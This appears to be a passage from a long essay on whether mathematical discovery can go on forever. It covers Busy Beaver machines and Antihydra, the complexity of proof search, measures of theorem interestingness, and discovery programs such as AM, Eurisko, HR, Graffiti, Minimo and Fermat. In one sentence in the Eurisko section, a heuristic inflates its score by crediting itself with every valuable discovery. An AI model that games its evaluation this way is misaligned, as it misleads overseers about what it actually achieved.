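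Nobody will ever run the record machine to the end, yet people know that it halts. They use programs that prove general rules about how a machine changes long blocks of the tape, then apply those rules instead of simulating every step. For the 2022 record holder, a program had to apply such rules 15 times and find the remainders when certain gigantic numbers are divided by 3. Number theory can give these remainders without computing the numbers themselves. For example, every power of 10 leaves remainder 1. A reasoner that understood the machine could therefore learn that it halts, even though no one could find this out by running it step by step.

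The main obstacle to finding BB(6) is a group of machines that nobody understands well enough to tell whether they halt. The best known is Antihydra, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* dates to June 2024. Its behaviour can be described by a sequence of whole numbers that starts at 8. If a number x in the sequence is even, the next is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. The first ten terms are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and 303. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

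The machine almost certainly never halts. Its progress can be tracked by a score that rises by 2 for each even number in the sequence and falls by 1 for each odd one, and the machine halts if the score drops below zero. If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the chance of the score ever falling by one point from its current level would be about 0.618. To halt the machine, the score would have to fall by more than a billion points from its level at the end of the sequence computed so far. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of that at 0.618 to the power of 1,073,720,885, which is less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million. This isn't a proof, because the sequence isn't random. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famously difficult question about a similar rule, and there are problems of the same type for at least a dozen other six-state machines.

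There are about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. When *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* appeared, 1,618 of them remained undecided. By 30 October 2026, 1,303 remained, or 608 if machines that behave equivalently are counted once. AI systems have contributed much more to this work than they did to the five-state case. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). Such predictions are a tradition, as they admit, and the earlier ones have mostly been wrong.

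If ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, is consistent, then there is a number of states n for which it can't prove the value of BB(n). Some Turing machine with n states goes through all the proofs in ZFC and halts only if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC can't prove that it does. ZFC therefore can't prove the value of BB(n) either, because a proof of the value, together with a long enough run of the machine, would prove that the machine never halts.

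According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 7,910 states in May 2016 and 432 in August 2025. Four records set between 11 and 21 October 2026, three of them with help from AI systems, lowered the number to 215. The five-state proof can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC first fails to determine the Busy Beaver value at between 6 and 215 states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZFC fails by 20 states and Peano arithmetic by 10.

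Whether a small machine halts can also depend on a well-known conjecture. One machine with 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Another, with 744 states, halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so the recent proof means that it never halts.

### How far blind search gets

The Busy Beaver numbers concern the hardest case of each size. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman describe provable mathematics as a whole, using a graph whose points are all the provable statements of a formal system. Each link joins the statements used in one deduction to the statement deduced from them. The axioms are at the bottom, and a statement's depth is the number of layers of deduction needed to reach it.

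Barkeshli and colleagues show that this graph grows at least doubly exponentially with depth. The simplest example is their "and" theorems, whose number squares at every layer. If we start with 10 statements, layer j holds about 10^(2^j) of these theorems, so layer 7 holds about 10¹²⁸.

A reasoner that can write down B statements reaches the depth j at which 10^(2^j) = B, so j = log₂(log₁₀ B). If B is 10²⁰, the depth is log₂ 20, or about 4.3. If B is a billion times larger, the depth is log₂ 29, or about 4.9, a gain of about half a layer. Each whole extra layer requires squaring B.

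Physics limits how large the budget can get. Quantum mechanics allows at most about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy. The observable universe contains very roughly 10⁶⁹ joules and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so it could have performed at most around 10¹²⁰ operations so far, a limit the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002). The expansion of the universe is also accelerating, which carries ever more matter out of reach. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that this limits any civilization to processing about 10¹²⁰ bits in total.

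A blind search limited to 10¹²⁰ operations would not finish layer 7 of the "and" theorems. A proof with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols is also far too long to write out in our universe, so a reasoner that accepted only Peano arithmetic could never prove the self-referring sentence above.

Most real proofs probably don't require combining every result with every other. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that in many proofs, each step combines the latest result with something from a fixed library of known facts. The number of possibilities then grows only exponentially with the number of steps. They also suggest that a good prover, by ignoring unpromising moves, behaves as if it had only slightly more than one option per step. The table compares the three cases, using 1.1 options per step as an illustration for the good prover.

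| Budget | Layers of "and" theorems | Steps with 10 options each | Steps with 1.1 options each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.3 | 20 | 480 |
| 10²⁹ | 4.9 | 29 | 700 |
| 10¹²⁰ | 6.9 | 120 | 2,900 |

Layers and steps are different units, since building one statement in layer 7 takes 127 pairings, but the last two columns can be compared with each other. Raising the budget from 10²⁰ to everything the universe could have computed makes the longest reachable proof six times as long. Cutting the effective options from 10 to 1.1 makes it about 24 times as long at any budget. Even with the larger budget, the better prover could not reach a proof of more than 2,900 steps unless it could shorten the proof with good definitions and lemmas.

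### P versus NP

Whether a prover can always do much better than blind search is closely related to the open question of P versus NP. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, because a program can check a completed grid quickly. The question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

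Suppose we are given a statement and a number n, and want to know whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is in NP, since checking a proof is mechanical. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. For example, a Sudoku grid has a solution exactly when the statement "this grid has a solution" has a short proof, consisting of the solution and a check that it follows the rules. A program that could quickly determine whether short proofs exist could therefore quickly determine which grids have solutions. Every other problem in NP can be translated into a question about short proofs in the same way.

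In March 1956, before anyone had defined P or NP, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about the work needed to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. He asked how fast that work must grow with n, even for the best possible machine. If it grew only like n or n², Gödel thought, a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. People could set n so high that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. Gödel considered it quite possible that the work grows this slowly.

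Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. The question was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems.

If P = NP and the algorithm for finding proofs were practical, finding a proof would be about as routine as checking one. If the number of steps grew like n², where n is the length of the proof, finding a proof of a million symbols would take around 10¹² steps, which a fast computer can perform in minutes. A talent for finding proofs would be worth much less, because anyone with the program could find any proof of manageable length. Theorems whose shortest proofs are enormous would stay out of reach, settling independent statements would still require new axioms, and someone would still have to decide which questions to ask.

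But P = NP might have no practical effect. If the best method took n¹⁰⁰ steps, finding a proof of a thousand symbols could take 10³⁰⁰ steps, far more than Lloyd's limit for the universe.

If P ≠ NP, then no program can quickly find a short proof in every case where one exists. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses an argument from this kind of hardness. Nathan Myhrvold holds that because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, people who can work on them need never fear running out of work. The essay answers that chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, yet computers beat humans at both.

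A more basic problem with Myhrvold's view is that these limits apply to people too. The essay quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would not reveal any difference between humans and machines, since a machine would only need better rules of thumb than ours to beat us. Similarly, two machines could both be unable to solve the hardest cases while one proved a thousand times as many theorems as the other.

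### Hard cases and the problems people choose

A problem is classed as NP-complete because of its worst cases, and typical cases can be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is hard in the worst case. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest.

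A nearly perfect answer is less useful in mathematics, because a proof with one false step isn't a proof. But mathematicians, unlike a program that has to solve whatever Sudoku it's given, can change the question when a conjecture is too hard. They can prove a special case or a weaker version, or work on something else.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the hard cases mostly lie outside human mathematics. Their example is the claim that a long, patternless logical formula has no solution. The proof may be little more than a list of failed attempts, which people can't understand and seldom care about.

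There are exceptions, though. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the positive whole numbers could be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They turned the question into a huge logical formula, and their proof took up 200 terabytes. The question is natural and easy to state, but the only known proof when they published it was of the sort that Barkeshli and colleagues exclude.

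Some problems are also hard in typical cases. If a cryptographer publishes the product of two secret 500-digit primes, a proof that it has a 500-digit factor takes only a few lines, consisting of the factor and a multiplication. Much encryption has depended on nobody being able to find such a proof. But cryptographers designed this problem to hide its solution, which isn't true of the open problems in number theory.

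It's hard to tell from mathematicians' past successes how often hardness is an obstacle, because they choose what to work on and, as Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge, may be finding the proofs that are easy to find. The six-state machines are a fairer sample in one respect, since the list includes every machine of that size, interesting or not. Known methods have settled all but about one in 25 million, although no single method could work for machines of every size. That success rate probably makes mathematics look easier than it is, since most small machines do nothing of interest. But the unsettled machines include Antihydra, which involves a question about odd and even numbers that a child could understand.

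## How interest in a theorem has been measured, and what programs built on the measures found

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English number theorist G. H. Hardy tried to explain why some true statements deserve a mathematician's time and others don't. One of his examples was that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of another four-digit number with the same digits in reverse (8712 is 4 × 2178, and 9801 is 9 × 1089). Hardy thought this suitable for a puzzle column. He gave the ancient Greek theorem that no fraction squares to 2 as an example of a serious one.

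Hardy called a theorem serious when it connects significant ideas, and an idea significant when it links naturally to many other mathematical ideas. He thought significant ideas had generality and depth. The fact about 8712 depends on writing numbers in base ten and leads to no further mathematics. The argument about the square root of 2 works for many other roots and shows that fractions are not enough for geometry. Hardy explained depth by picturing ideas in layers, with the deeper ones usually harder to reach.

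This account seems roughly right, but Hardy gave no way to calculate seriousness and admitted that depth was hard to define. A program that looks for interesting mathematics needs a score it can compute.

### Long proofs of short statements

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman propose a measure that they call efficiency:

E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

Here l(P) is the length of the statement P. Barkeshli and colleagues calculate m(P) by adding up the lengths of all the statements in each proof of P and taking the smallest total.

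Suppose theorem A is 30 symbols long, and its simplest proof has 60 lines that average 50 symbols. Then m is 3,000 and E is 100. Theorem B is 600 symbols long, and its simplest proof has 100 lines that average 90 symbols, so m is 9,000 and E is 15. B's proof is three times as long, but A scores higher because citing A replaces 3,000 symbols with 30.

No program can calculate m(P) for every statement of arithmetic, because such a program would also reveal which statements have proofs. For a finite stock of statements and proofs, such as everything known on a certain date, a program can find the simplest proof of each statement, but the score then depends on the stock. If someone adds a lemma that gives A in six lines of 50 symbols, A's efficiency drops from 100 to 10, which puts A below B.

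Efficiency also gives odd results in extreme cases. The short self-referring sentence whose proofs in Peano arithmetic all have at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols would score higher than every theorem in the textbooks. Hardy's favourite examples of serious theorems would score low, because their proofs take half a page. A high score seems neither necessary nor sufficient for interest, though it may be a useful clue.

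### Usefulness and compression

Another approach is to look at a theorem's role in the rest of mathematics. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an important theorem may be a hub, which many later results depend on, or a bottleneck, which connects areas that are otherwise mostly separate. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, relies on a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, which come from different parts of mathematics.

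They also discuss a formula from research on program libraries that gives the value of adding a lemma or definition A:

U(A) = cost of the library − cost of A − cost of the library rewritten to use A

Say a library has 5,000 lines, and 50 of its proofs repeat the same 30-line argument. Stating and proving that argument once, as a lemma, takes 32 lines. If each copy becomes a one-line citation, the rest of the library shrinks to 3,550 lines, so the lemma is worth 5,000 − 32 − 3,550 = 1,418 lines. If only one proof had contained the argument, the lemma would be worth −3 lines. The formula leaves out one drawback, which is that each extra lemma gives a prover one more option to consider at every step.

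In the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory, something is interesting to a learner to the extent that the learner is getting better at compressing it. A learner that stores the first thousand square numbers one by one needs about 17,000 bits. When it notices that the gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and so on, it can replace the list with a rule of perhaps 100 bits. The squares are very interesting at that moment and dull afterwards, because the learner can't compress them any further. The bits of Chaitin's Omega are never interesting, since no learner can compress them much. This seems right, and it follows from the general theory without a special rule against random digits.

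### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared several measures with choices mathematicians had made. Contributors to Lean's main library list each file's main results in its documentation, and 3,205 theorems appear on those lists. Gangloff took pairs of theorems from the same branch of mathematics, one listed and one not, and checked how often each measure scored the listed one higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

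| Measure | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| How much later theorems use it | 58.1% |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 68.5% |
| Height of the chain of results beneath it | 72.5% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 75.9% |
| All measures available once a proof exists | 78.3% |
| The same measures plus the model's rating | 81.3% |

The combination of measures did better than any single one. In line with Hardy's views, the weights that fitted best favour theorems that rest on a deep chain of earlier results from several branches of mathematics. Later use did poorly partly because the lists are meant to contain main results, and hundreds of proofs can cite a routine lemma that nobody considers a main result.

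For definitions, later use was the best predictor, at 67.7%, while measures available when the definition is written reached only 60.9%. A mathematician or a program therefore can't easily tell whether a new concept is good until someone has tried to use it. The measures can identify the right general area but are bad at choosing the exact statement. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of real theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the measures picked the real theorem only 33% of the time, against 21% for chance, and this small advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant.

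### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was the first famous attempt to have a computer explore mathematics without a set goal. In the mid-1970s Lenat gave it about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb (243, according to Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues' 2025 paper *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*). Some heuristics proposed tasks and others scored how promising they were, and AM always worked on the task with the highest score. For example, one heuristic favoured generalising any concept that had hardly any examples.

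AM began with a short program that tests whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and that the rest of the lists are equal. AM deleted the check on the first items. The new test is true whenever two lists have the same length, which led AM to the whole numbers. It went on to addition, multiplication, divisors and prime numbers, and it conjectured that every number breaks into primes in only one way. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that AM supported its conjectures with examples and never tried to prove them.

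As AM moved further from sets, more of its new concepts were pointless, and it eventually stopped finding interesting ones. Lenat's first explanation was that AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so it was exploring numbers with heuristics meant for sets. He therefore designed his next program, Eurisko, to modify its own heuristics as well, and to score each one by its record of leading to valuable results. Its best-known successes came outside mathematics, including wins in two national tournaments of a naval-style space war game. In one run, a new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible score because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko found something valuable.

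In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a better explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM created new concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Lisp is so close to mathematical notation that a small change to a short definition often gives another meaningful one, as with the test for equal lists. Advanced concepts have longer definitions, and small changes to those usually give nonsense.

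If AM has 20 possible changes to try at each step, it needs at most 20 attempts to find a good new concept that is one change away. If the nearest good concept is six changes away, it may need 20⁶, or 64 million. A more powerful computer would help only a little. AM lacked a way to turn each advanced concept into a new basic term, so that the next good idea would again be one change away.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's descriptions of AM didn't fully match how it worked, which makes it hard to tell how much of what it discovered Lenat had unintentionally built in.

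### HR and Graffiti

Simon Colton's program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, replaced AM's hundreds of heuristics with a few general rules for making concepts. Starting from "a × b = c", one rule gives "a divides c" by requiring only that some b exists. Another counts the possible values of a for each c, which gives the number of divisors of c. A third fixes that count at 2, which gives the primes.

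HR's measures of interest were also simple. Two of them, in the versions that Tsoukalas and colleagues later reimplemented, are:

- Applicability is the share of known cases that fit the concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 100 there are 25 primes, so primality scores 0.25.
- Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to make the concept. Primality took three steps, so it scores 1/3.

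HR's inventions included the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 8 has four divisors, and 4 divides 8. HR also conjectured that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. This is true, because all the divisors of an odd number are odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Two mathematicians turned out to have defined the same numbers in 1990, which at least suggests that HR's criteria for interesting concepts weren't peculiar to HR. The program could always produce more concepts by applying its rules again, but the concepts became too complicated to be worth reading about, so Colton limited the number of steps.

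Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed at the University of Houston in the 1980s, had more influence on working mathematicians. It calculated a list of quantities for each graph (a network of points and lines) in a collection, then looked for inequalities between the quantities that held for every graph in the collection. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two joined by a line. In a path of three points, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, which average 4/3, and the largest such set is the two end points, so its size is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and Graffiti's other conjectures led to many more papers.

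Graffiti's later test of interest required a new inequality to give a tighter limit than all the earlier ones for at least one graph in the collection. This filter works well, but the program must eventually stop. Once some earlier inequality gives the exact value for each graph, no new inequality can be tighter anywhere, and the program can report nothing more until someone adds another graph. The added graph was usually a counterexample to one of the program's conjectures. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the newest version, Graffiti³, adds graphs of its own to try to disprove its conjectures.

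### Minimo and Fermat

Recent programs learn what to look for. Poesia and colleagues' Minimo starts with an untrained language model and the axioms of a small theory, such as arithmetic or group theory (the algebra of reversible operations). It aims for conjectures that it can only just prove. In each of five rounds, it wrote 200 conjectures, searched for proofs and trained on the results. At first it proved only 10–20% of each batch, but it also learned from failed searches. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 on the way, and Minimo trained on that proof as if it had been the goal. Without this method, it ended up writing only easy conjectures.

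Minimo did get better. Its longest proofs in group theory grew from 4 steps to 9, and in arithmetic from 4 to 7. Only the final version could prove that Sa + b = S(a + b), the fact about Peano arithmetic that takes a short induction. The gains in proving shrank in the last rounds, though, and the conjectures became harder mainly by becoming longer. The group-theory conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was this one, where e is the operation that changes nothing:

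If e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Minimo's results are not deep. Poesia and colleagues say this is because Minimo never adds a theorem or definition to its library, so it has to start every proof from the axioms.

Its measure is another likely cause. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to rate competition problems for difficulty and interest. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with at least 90% for AI reasoning models. Difficulty is therefore a risky stand-in for interest, and asking a reasoning model which problems are interesting may amount to asking which are hard.

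Tsoukalas and colleagues built Fermat, a system that can add new definitions and learns its measure of interest. It uses rules like HR's. A language model writes small programs that score concepts, and the system keeps the programs that lead it to rediscover the most items from a fixed list. The list for number theory has 180 concepts and theorems from a textbook, and the list for a number system with only 27 elements has 67. The table gives the average number of items found per 60-second run.

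| Measure of interest | Starting from 0 and "next number" | Starting from basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Equal mix of HR's measures | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Evolved by a language model | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved, with a store of reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Fermat reached addition, multiplication and divisibility when it started from 0 and "next number", and also reached powers and primes when it started from basic arithmetic. Even with the best measure, it found only about 24 of the 180 items. By the time it discovered primes, it had accumulated so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with the primes. The search for better measures also levelled off. It improved quickly at first with reusable parts, then slowed because the language model kept returning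 to the same ones.

A more basic problem with learning interest this way is that Fermat's measures score well if they lead to things already in a textbook. A high score therefore isn't much evidence that they would rate highly a good concept that nobody has thought of.

### Programs that build on their own theorems

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for an autonomous discoverer. The last is that a program that repeatedly adds its discoveries to its knowledge and runs again should make new discoveries in every round, without end. They call this kind of continued discovery the acid test, and wrote in 2026 that as far as they knew no system had passed it. When they had three AI models grade earlier systems on this criterion, all three gave Graffiti a fail, while Minimo and Fermat each got one pass and two partial passes.

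*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) is the closest recent attempt. Its program starts from three axioms and one rule for propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Unlike Minimo, the program keeps some of its theorems as lemmas. To choose them, it discards special cases of other theorems, then prefers theorems that it has proved but often fails to prove again. If it has tried a theorem n times and succeeded m times, it estimates its success rate as (m + 1)/(n + 2). A theorem proved once in eight attempts gets 0.2 and is a good candidate, because citing it would save a difficult search.

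The number of theorems kept rising over six rounds, to tens of thousands. They included 30% of a set of 30 textbook problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could prove about 23% in the same system. Giving GPT-5 the program's lemmas improved its score. The program added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and then 0 lemmas in successive rounds. Each number is half the one before, rounded down, so Ota and colleagues most likely fixed the numbers in advance, and the decline probably doesn't show that the program was running out of lemmas to add.

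Whether this program meets the last criterion is unclear. It found new theorems in every round, but so would a program that joined old theorems with "and". The criterion is demanding only if something other than the program's own count determines what is a discovery, and the textbook problems provide only a small outside check. The program also ran for only six rounds. No finite run could prove that discoveries will continue forever, though a long run could show that they had stopped.

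Other systems from 2026 choose some of their own questions. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), one agent proposes statements and earns a reward when one passes a threshold for provability. A sceptical agent tries to prevent the reward by controlling which data the first agent sees. Each episode ends when a statement passes the threshold, so a successful episode produces one such statement rather than a growing theory.

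*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes a far more powerful system, which chooses and revises intermediate questions as it works toward a larger goal. The system answered a question that Yukich posed in 1989 and proved a conjecture that Le Gall made in 2014. It also produced extensions and new conjectures from nine Erdős problems that others had already solved. But people chose the starting problems, so these successes are better evidence of the system's ability to reach a goal than of its ability to choose one.

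### What a stall shows

A program may stop finding interesting mathematics because it lacks the right concepts, because its measure of interest is misleading, or because its domain has none left. It may also need more computing time, since blind search runs into doubly exponential growth very quickly. The best way to distinguish these causes is to vary one while holding the others fixed.

The cleanest comparison comes from Fermat, where a better measure raised the average from 4.4 items to 24, starting from basic arithmetic with the same rules and the same 60 seconds. Random choice and HR's measures therefore did badly because of how they chose, not because the rules limited them. For Minimo and AM, the evidence points more towards a problem with how they handled concepts. Minimo couldn't name anything it had found, and AM could name things but had no good way to build on the complicated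 ones. Nobody has rerun either program with only that defect repaired, so these explanations are plausible but not established.

Mathematicians have made many discoveries about primes since AM stopped making its own, so we can be surer that number theory itself wasn't the reason it stopped.

Some domains can in principle be exhausted. In the system with 27 elements, every property of a single element corresponds to the set of elements that have it, and there are only 2²⁷ such sets, or about 134 million. A program that studied only these properties could list all the sets, and any later definition would describe a set already on the list. The whole numbers have infinitely many distinct properties, so they have no such limit.

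Hadari and Koberda propose an experiment that could separate these explanations on a larger scale. They want to build artificial communities of mathematicians with different concepts, abilities and standards, and compare the mathematics that each develops. If the communities stalled in different places, the likely cause would be their concepts or standards. Stalling in the same place would be some evidence that the domain was running out, unless the communities shared a blind spot, which they might well do if they all learned from human mathematics.

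## Whether the supply of interesting mathematics ends

The best argument that interesting mathematics must end is that an interesting theorem has to be short enough for someone to grasp, and a fixed language has only finitely many statements that short. So there are only finitely many interesting theorems, and nobody can keep finding new ones forever.

In a language with q symbols there are q strings of length 1, q² of length 2, and so on. The number of strings with at most n symbols is therefore

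q + q² + … + qⁿ = (qⁿ⁺¹ − q) / (q − 1)

There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of up to 200 symbols drawn from a set of 100, and 200 symbols is enough for many theorems as textbooks state them. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and many of the rest are false or dull, so there must be far fewer interesting theorems.

### Leibniz's horizon

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out this count in *De l'horison de la doctrine humaine* ("On the horizon of human doctrine"), written sometime between 1693 and 1701. He wanted a number larger than the number of all the truths and falsehoods that people can state. His model was Archimedes, who had shown how to name a number larger than the number of sand grains that would fill the space between the earth and the sky.

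Leibniz left out feelings and sensations that nobody can put into words, and considered everything that people can write with 24 letters. There are 24 words of one letter, 576 of two and 13,824 of three, including those that mean nothing. He also needed a limit on the length of a statement. A page seemed too short, because sentences in some legal documents ran to several sheets before the verb. So he took the longest text that anyone could read in a lifetime, allowing for a reader who got through ten million letters a day for a thousand years, or 3.65 × 10¹² letters in total. After some rounding up, his limit on the number of possible statements was a 1 followed by 7.3 trillion zeros. He reckoned that twenty thousand scribes could write out that number in about 37 years.

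Leibniz reasoned that if humanity stayed as it is and produced at least one new statement every million years, people would eventually be able only to repeat, word for word, what others had said. But he doubted that any such rate would last. He thought it more likely that each new statement would be harder to find than the last, so the supply might never run out, just as a hyperbola approaches a straight line without ever touching it.

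The comparison with the hyperbola doesn't quite work, because the gap between a curve and a line can halve forever, while the number of unsaid statements is a whole number and can shrink only finitely many times. Either people eventually say everything, or they stop saying anything new while some things remain unsaid. In *Demonstrationes de universo immenso aeternoque*, a draft from no later than February 1701, Leibniz allows that some things might never be said, even though a time must come when people say nothing new. David Forman, a philosopher who has translated several of these texts, stresses this point in *Leibniz on Human Finitude, Progress, and Eternal Recurrence*.

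Mathematical discoveries would probably stop before all the interesting mathematics had been found. There are finitely many theorems of up to 200 symbols, but no program can calculate from a theorem's length how long its proof might be. A reasoner could therefore find most of the short theorems and then search forever without learning whether the remaining short statements are theorems.

Leibniz also answered his own argument by saying that minds may not stay as they are. Even the title of his fragment *The Horizon of Everything Human* limits the claim to "humans as they are now". He thought there might already be creatures who find our most tangled mathematical propositions as easy as we find a simple syllogism. In *Apokatastasis panton*, which he wrote in 1715 and Forman translated in 2017, he considers minds that seek truth forever. They would eventually have to repeat all the theorems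 that fit on a page, so new theorems would have to grow longer without limit, and the minds would have to become able to grasp them.

Chaitin quotes a similar passage, in which Leibniz adds that every mind has a horizon for its present capacity but none for its future capacity. Chaitin takes Leibniz to mean theorems whose proofs have a limited size. But the 1715 draft limits the length of the theorem itself, which makes the stock of theorems much harder to exhaust, because short theorems can have enormously long proofs.

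The counting argument is valid, but we can infer little from it about when the supply would end. Suppose only one string in 10²⁰⁰ is an interesting theorem. There would still be 10²⁰⁰ interesting theorems of up to 200 symbols, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's limit for the universe, so no physical reasoner would come near the end. The limit on supply would matter in practice only if interesting theorems were much shorter or much rarer than assumed here.

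### New definitions for old lengths

The counting argument also assumes that the language stays fixed. Forman objects that a string of letters has meaning only in some language, and the same string could express different truths in different languages, perhaps infinitely many of them. Forman partly defends Leibniz by suggesting that Leibniz was mainly interested in general theorems, which an encyclopedia could collect whatever language people first wrote them in.

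This defence works less well for mathematics, where people keep changing the language by adding definitions. Take the theorem that for every n above 1 there is a prime between n and 2n. Without the word "prime", we would have to say that there is a number p between n and 2n such that whenever a × b = p, either a or b is 1. Without a symbol for multiplication, the statement would be longer still.

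Suppose each new layer of definitions lets one symbol stand for ten symbols from the layer below. A symbol in the sixth layer then stands for a million basic symbols, and a two-line statement may be 200 million symbols long in the original language. A student who has learned the definitions can understand the statement, although nobody could have grasped it in its original form. The number of statements that fit on two lines may stay the same, but the statements themselves are different, so a mathematician who had exhausted the old ones would have a new supply.

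Mathematicians already depend heavily on this, as the proofs in Lean's library show. In *Post-Human Mathematics*, Ruelle (2013) attributes the habit to the human brain's limited short-term memory and its tendency to make mistakes. People therefore write mathematics in units of a few lines, using definitions to keep them short, whereas a computer could handle a hundred thousand pages.

Hadari and Koberda build on a scheme by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as a language, a stock of accepted statements, accepted ways of reasoning, questions people think important, and standards for good work. Mathematics progresses when any of these changes, but the counting argument allows only the stock of statements to grow.

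Leibniz came close to this point too. In the *Demonstrationes* he expected more perfect minds to have "other, deeper notions" and to grasp longer truths. But he also held that clear notions can offer only new combinations of old material. A definition reconciles the two ideas, because it turns a combination into a single notion that people can combine further.

A well-known paradox also depends on a change of language. Suppose a number is dull if no description of it has fewer than 100 symbols. Only finitely many descriptions are that short, so some numbers are dull. But "the smallest number with no description of fewer than 100 symbols" is a description with fewer than 100 symbols. The contradiction disappears if we count only descriptions in one fixed language, because the phrase then belongs to a richer language that can discuss descriptions in the first. Every language leaves some numbers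 without a short description, and a richer language can pick out the smallest of them. This is a more rigorous version of the old joke about the smallest uninteresting number, but it has the same weakness, because being able to pick out a number doesn't make it worth knowing about.

### Whether renewal can go on forever

The counting argument still applies to a mind of fixed size, though definitions raise the limit. Someone who hasn't learned the definitions can't understand a statement in the sixth layer. If a reasoner has to hold both the statement and all the definitions behind it in a memory of M symbols, it can grasp at most about q^M combinations, compared with the earlier limit of qⁿ.

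The reasoner might avoid this by forgetting the lower layers. People do arithmetic with decimals without recalling how logicians construct the real numbers, and Barkeshli and colleagues note that an abstraction hides the details of what it stands for. A library could store the old definitions and grow without limit. But if the reasoner's own memory holds M symbols, each of q possible kinds, it can have only q^M different contents, so eventually two different discoveries would leave the reasoner in the same state. Leibniz similarly thought that past ages would return in a form that people couldn't distinguish from the original, though the two would never be perfectly alike.

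A reasoner whose memory stops growing will therefore eventually run out of discoveries that are new to it, as Leibniz said. If Krauss and Starkman are right about the limits on computation, memory in our universe probably can't grow forever. That would limit how much mathematics a reasoner could reach, but there could still be interesting mathematics beyond that limit.

The new definitions might also not be worth having. Anyone can invent a term, and the program AM invented many pointless ones. A useful definition has to shorten a lot of mathematics at once, and it isn't obvious that there are always more useful definitions to find.

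Barkeshli and colleagues cite a compression model that represents a piece of mathematics as a string of basic symbols and a definition as a name for part of a string. The model compares two extreme cases.

In one case, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a string is just a tally of how many times each symbol occurs. With three symbols, there are 5,151 tallies of length 100 and 20,301 of length 200, so doubling the length multiplies the number by about four. This growth is polynomial, meaning that the number grows like a fixed power of the length. A few definitions can also make long strings much shorter. With names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies of a symbol, we can write 999,999 copies using only 54 symbols, much as in decimal notation.

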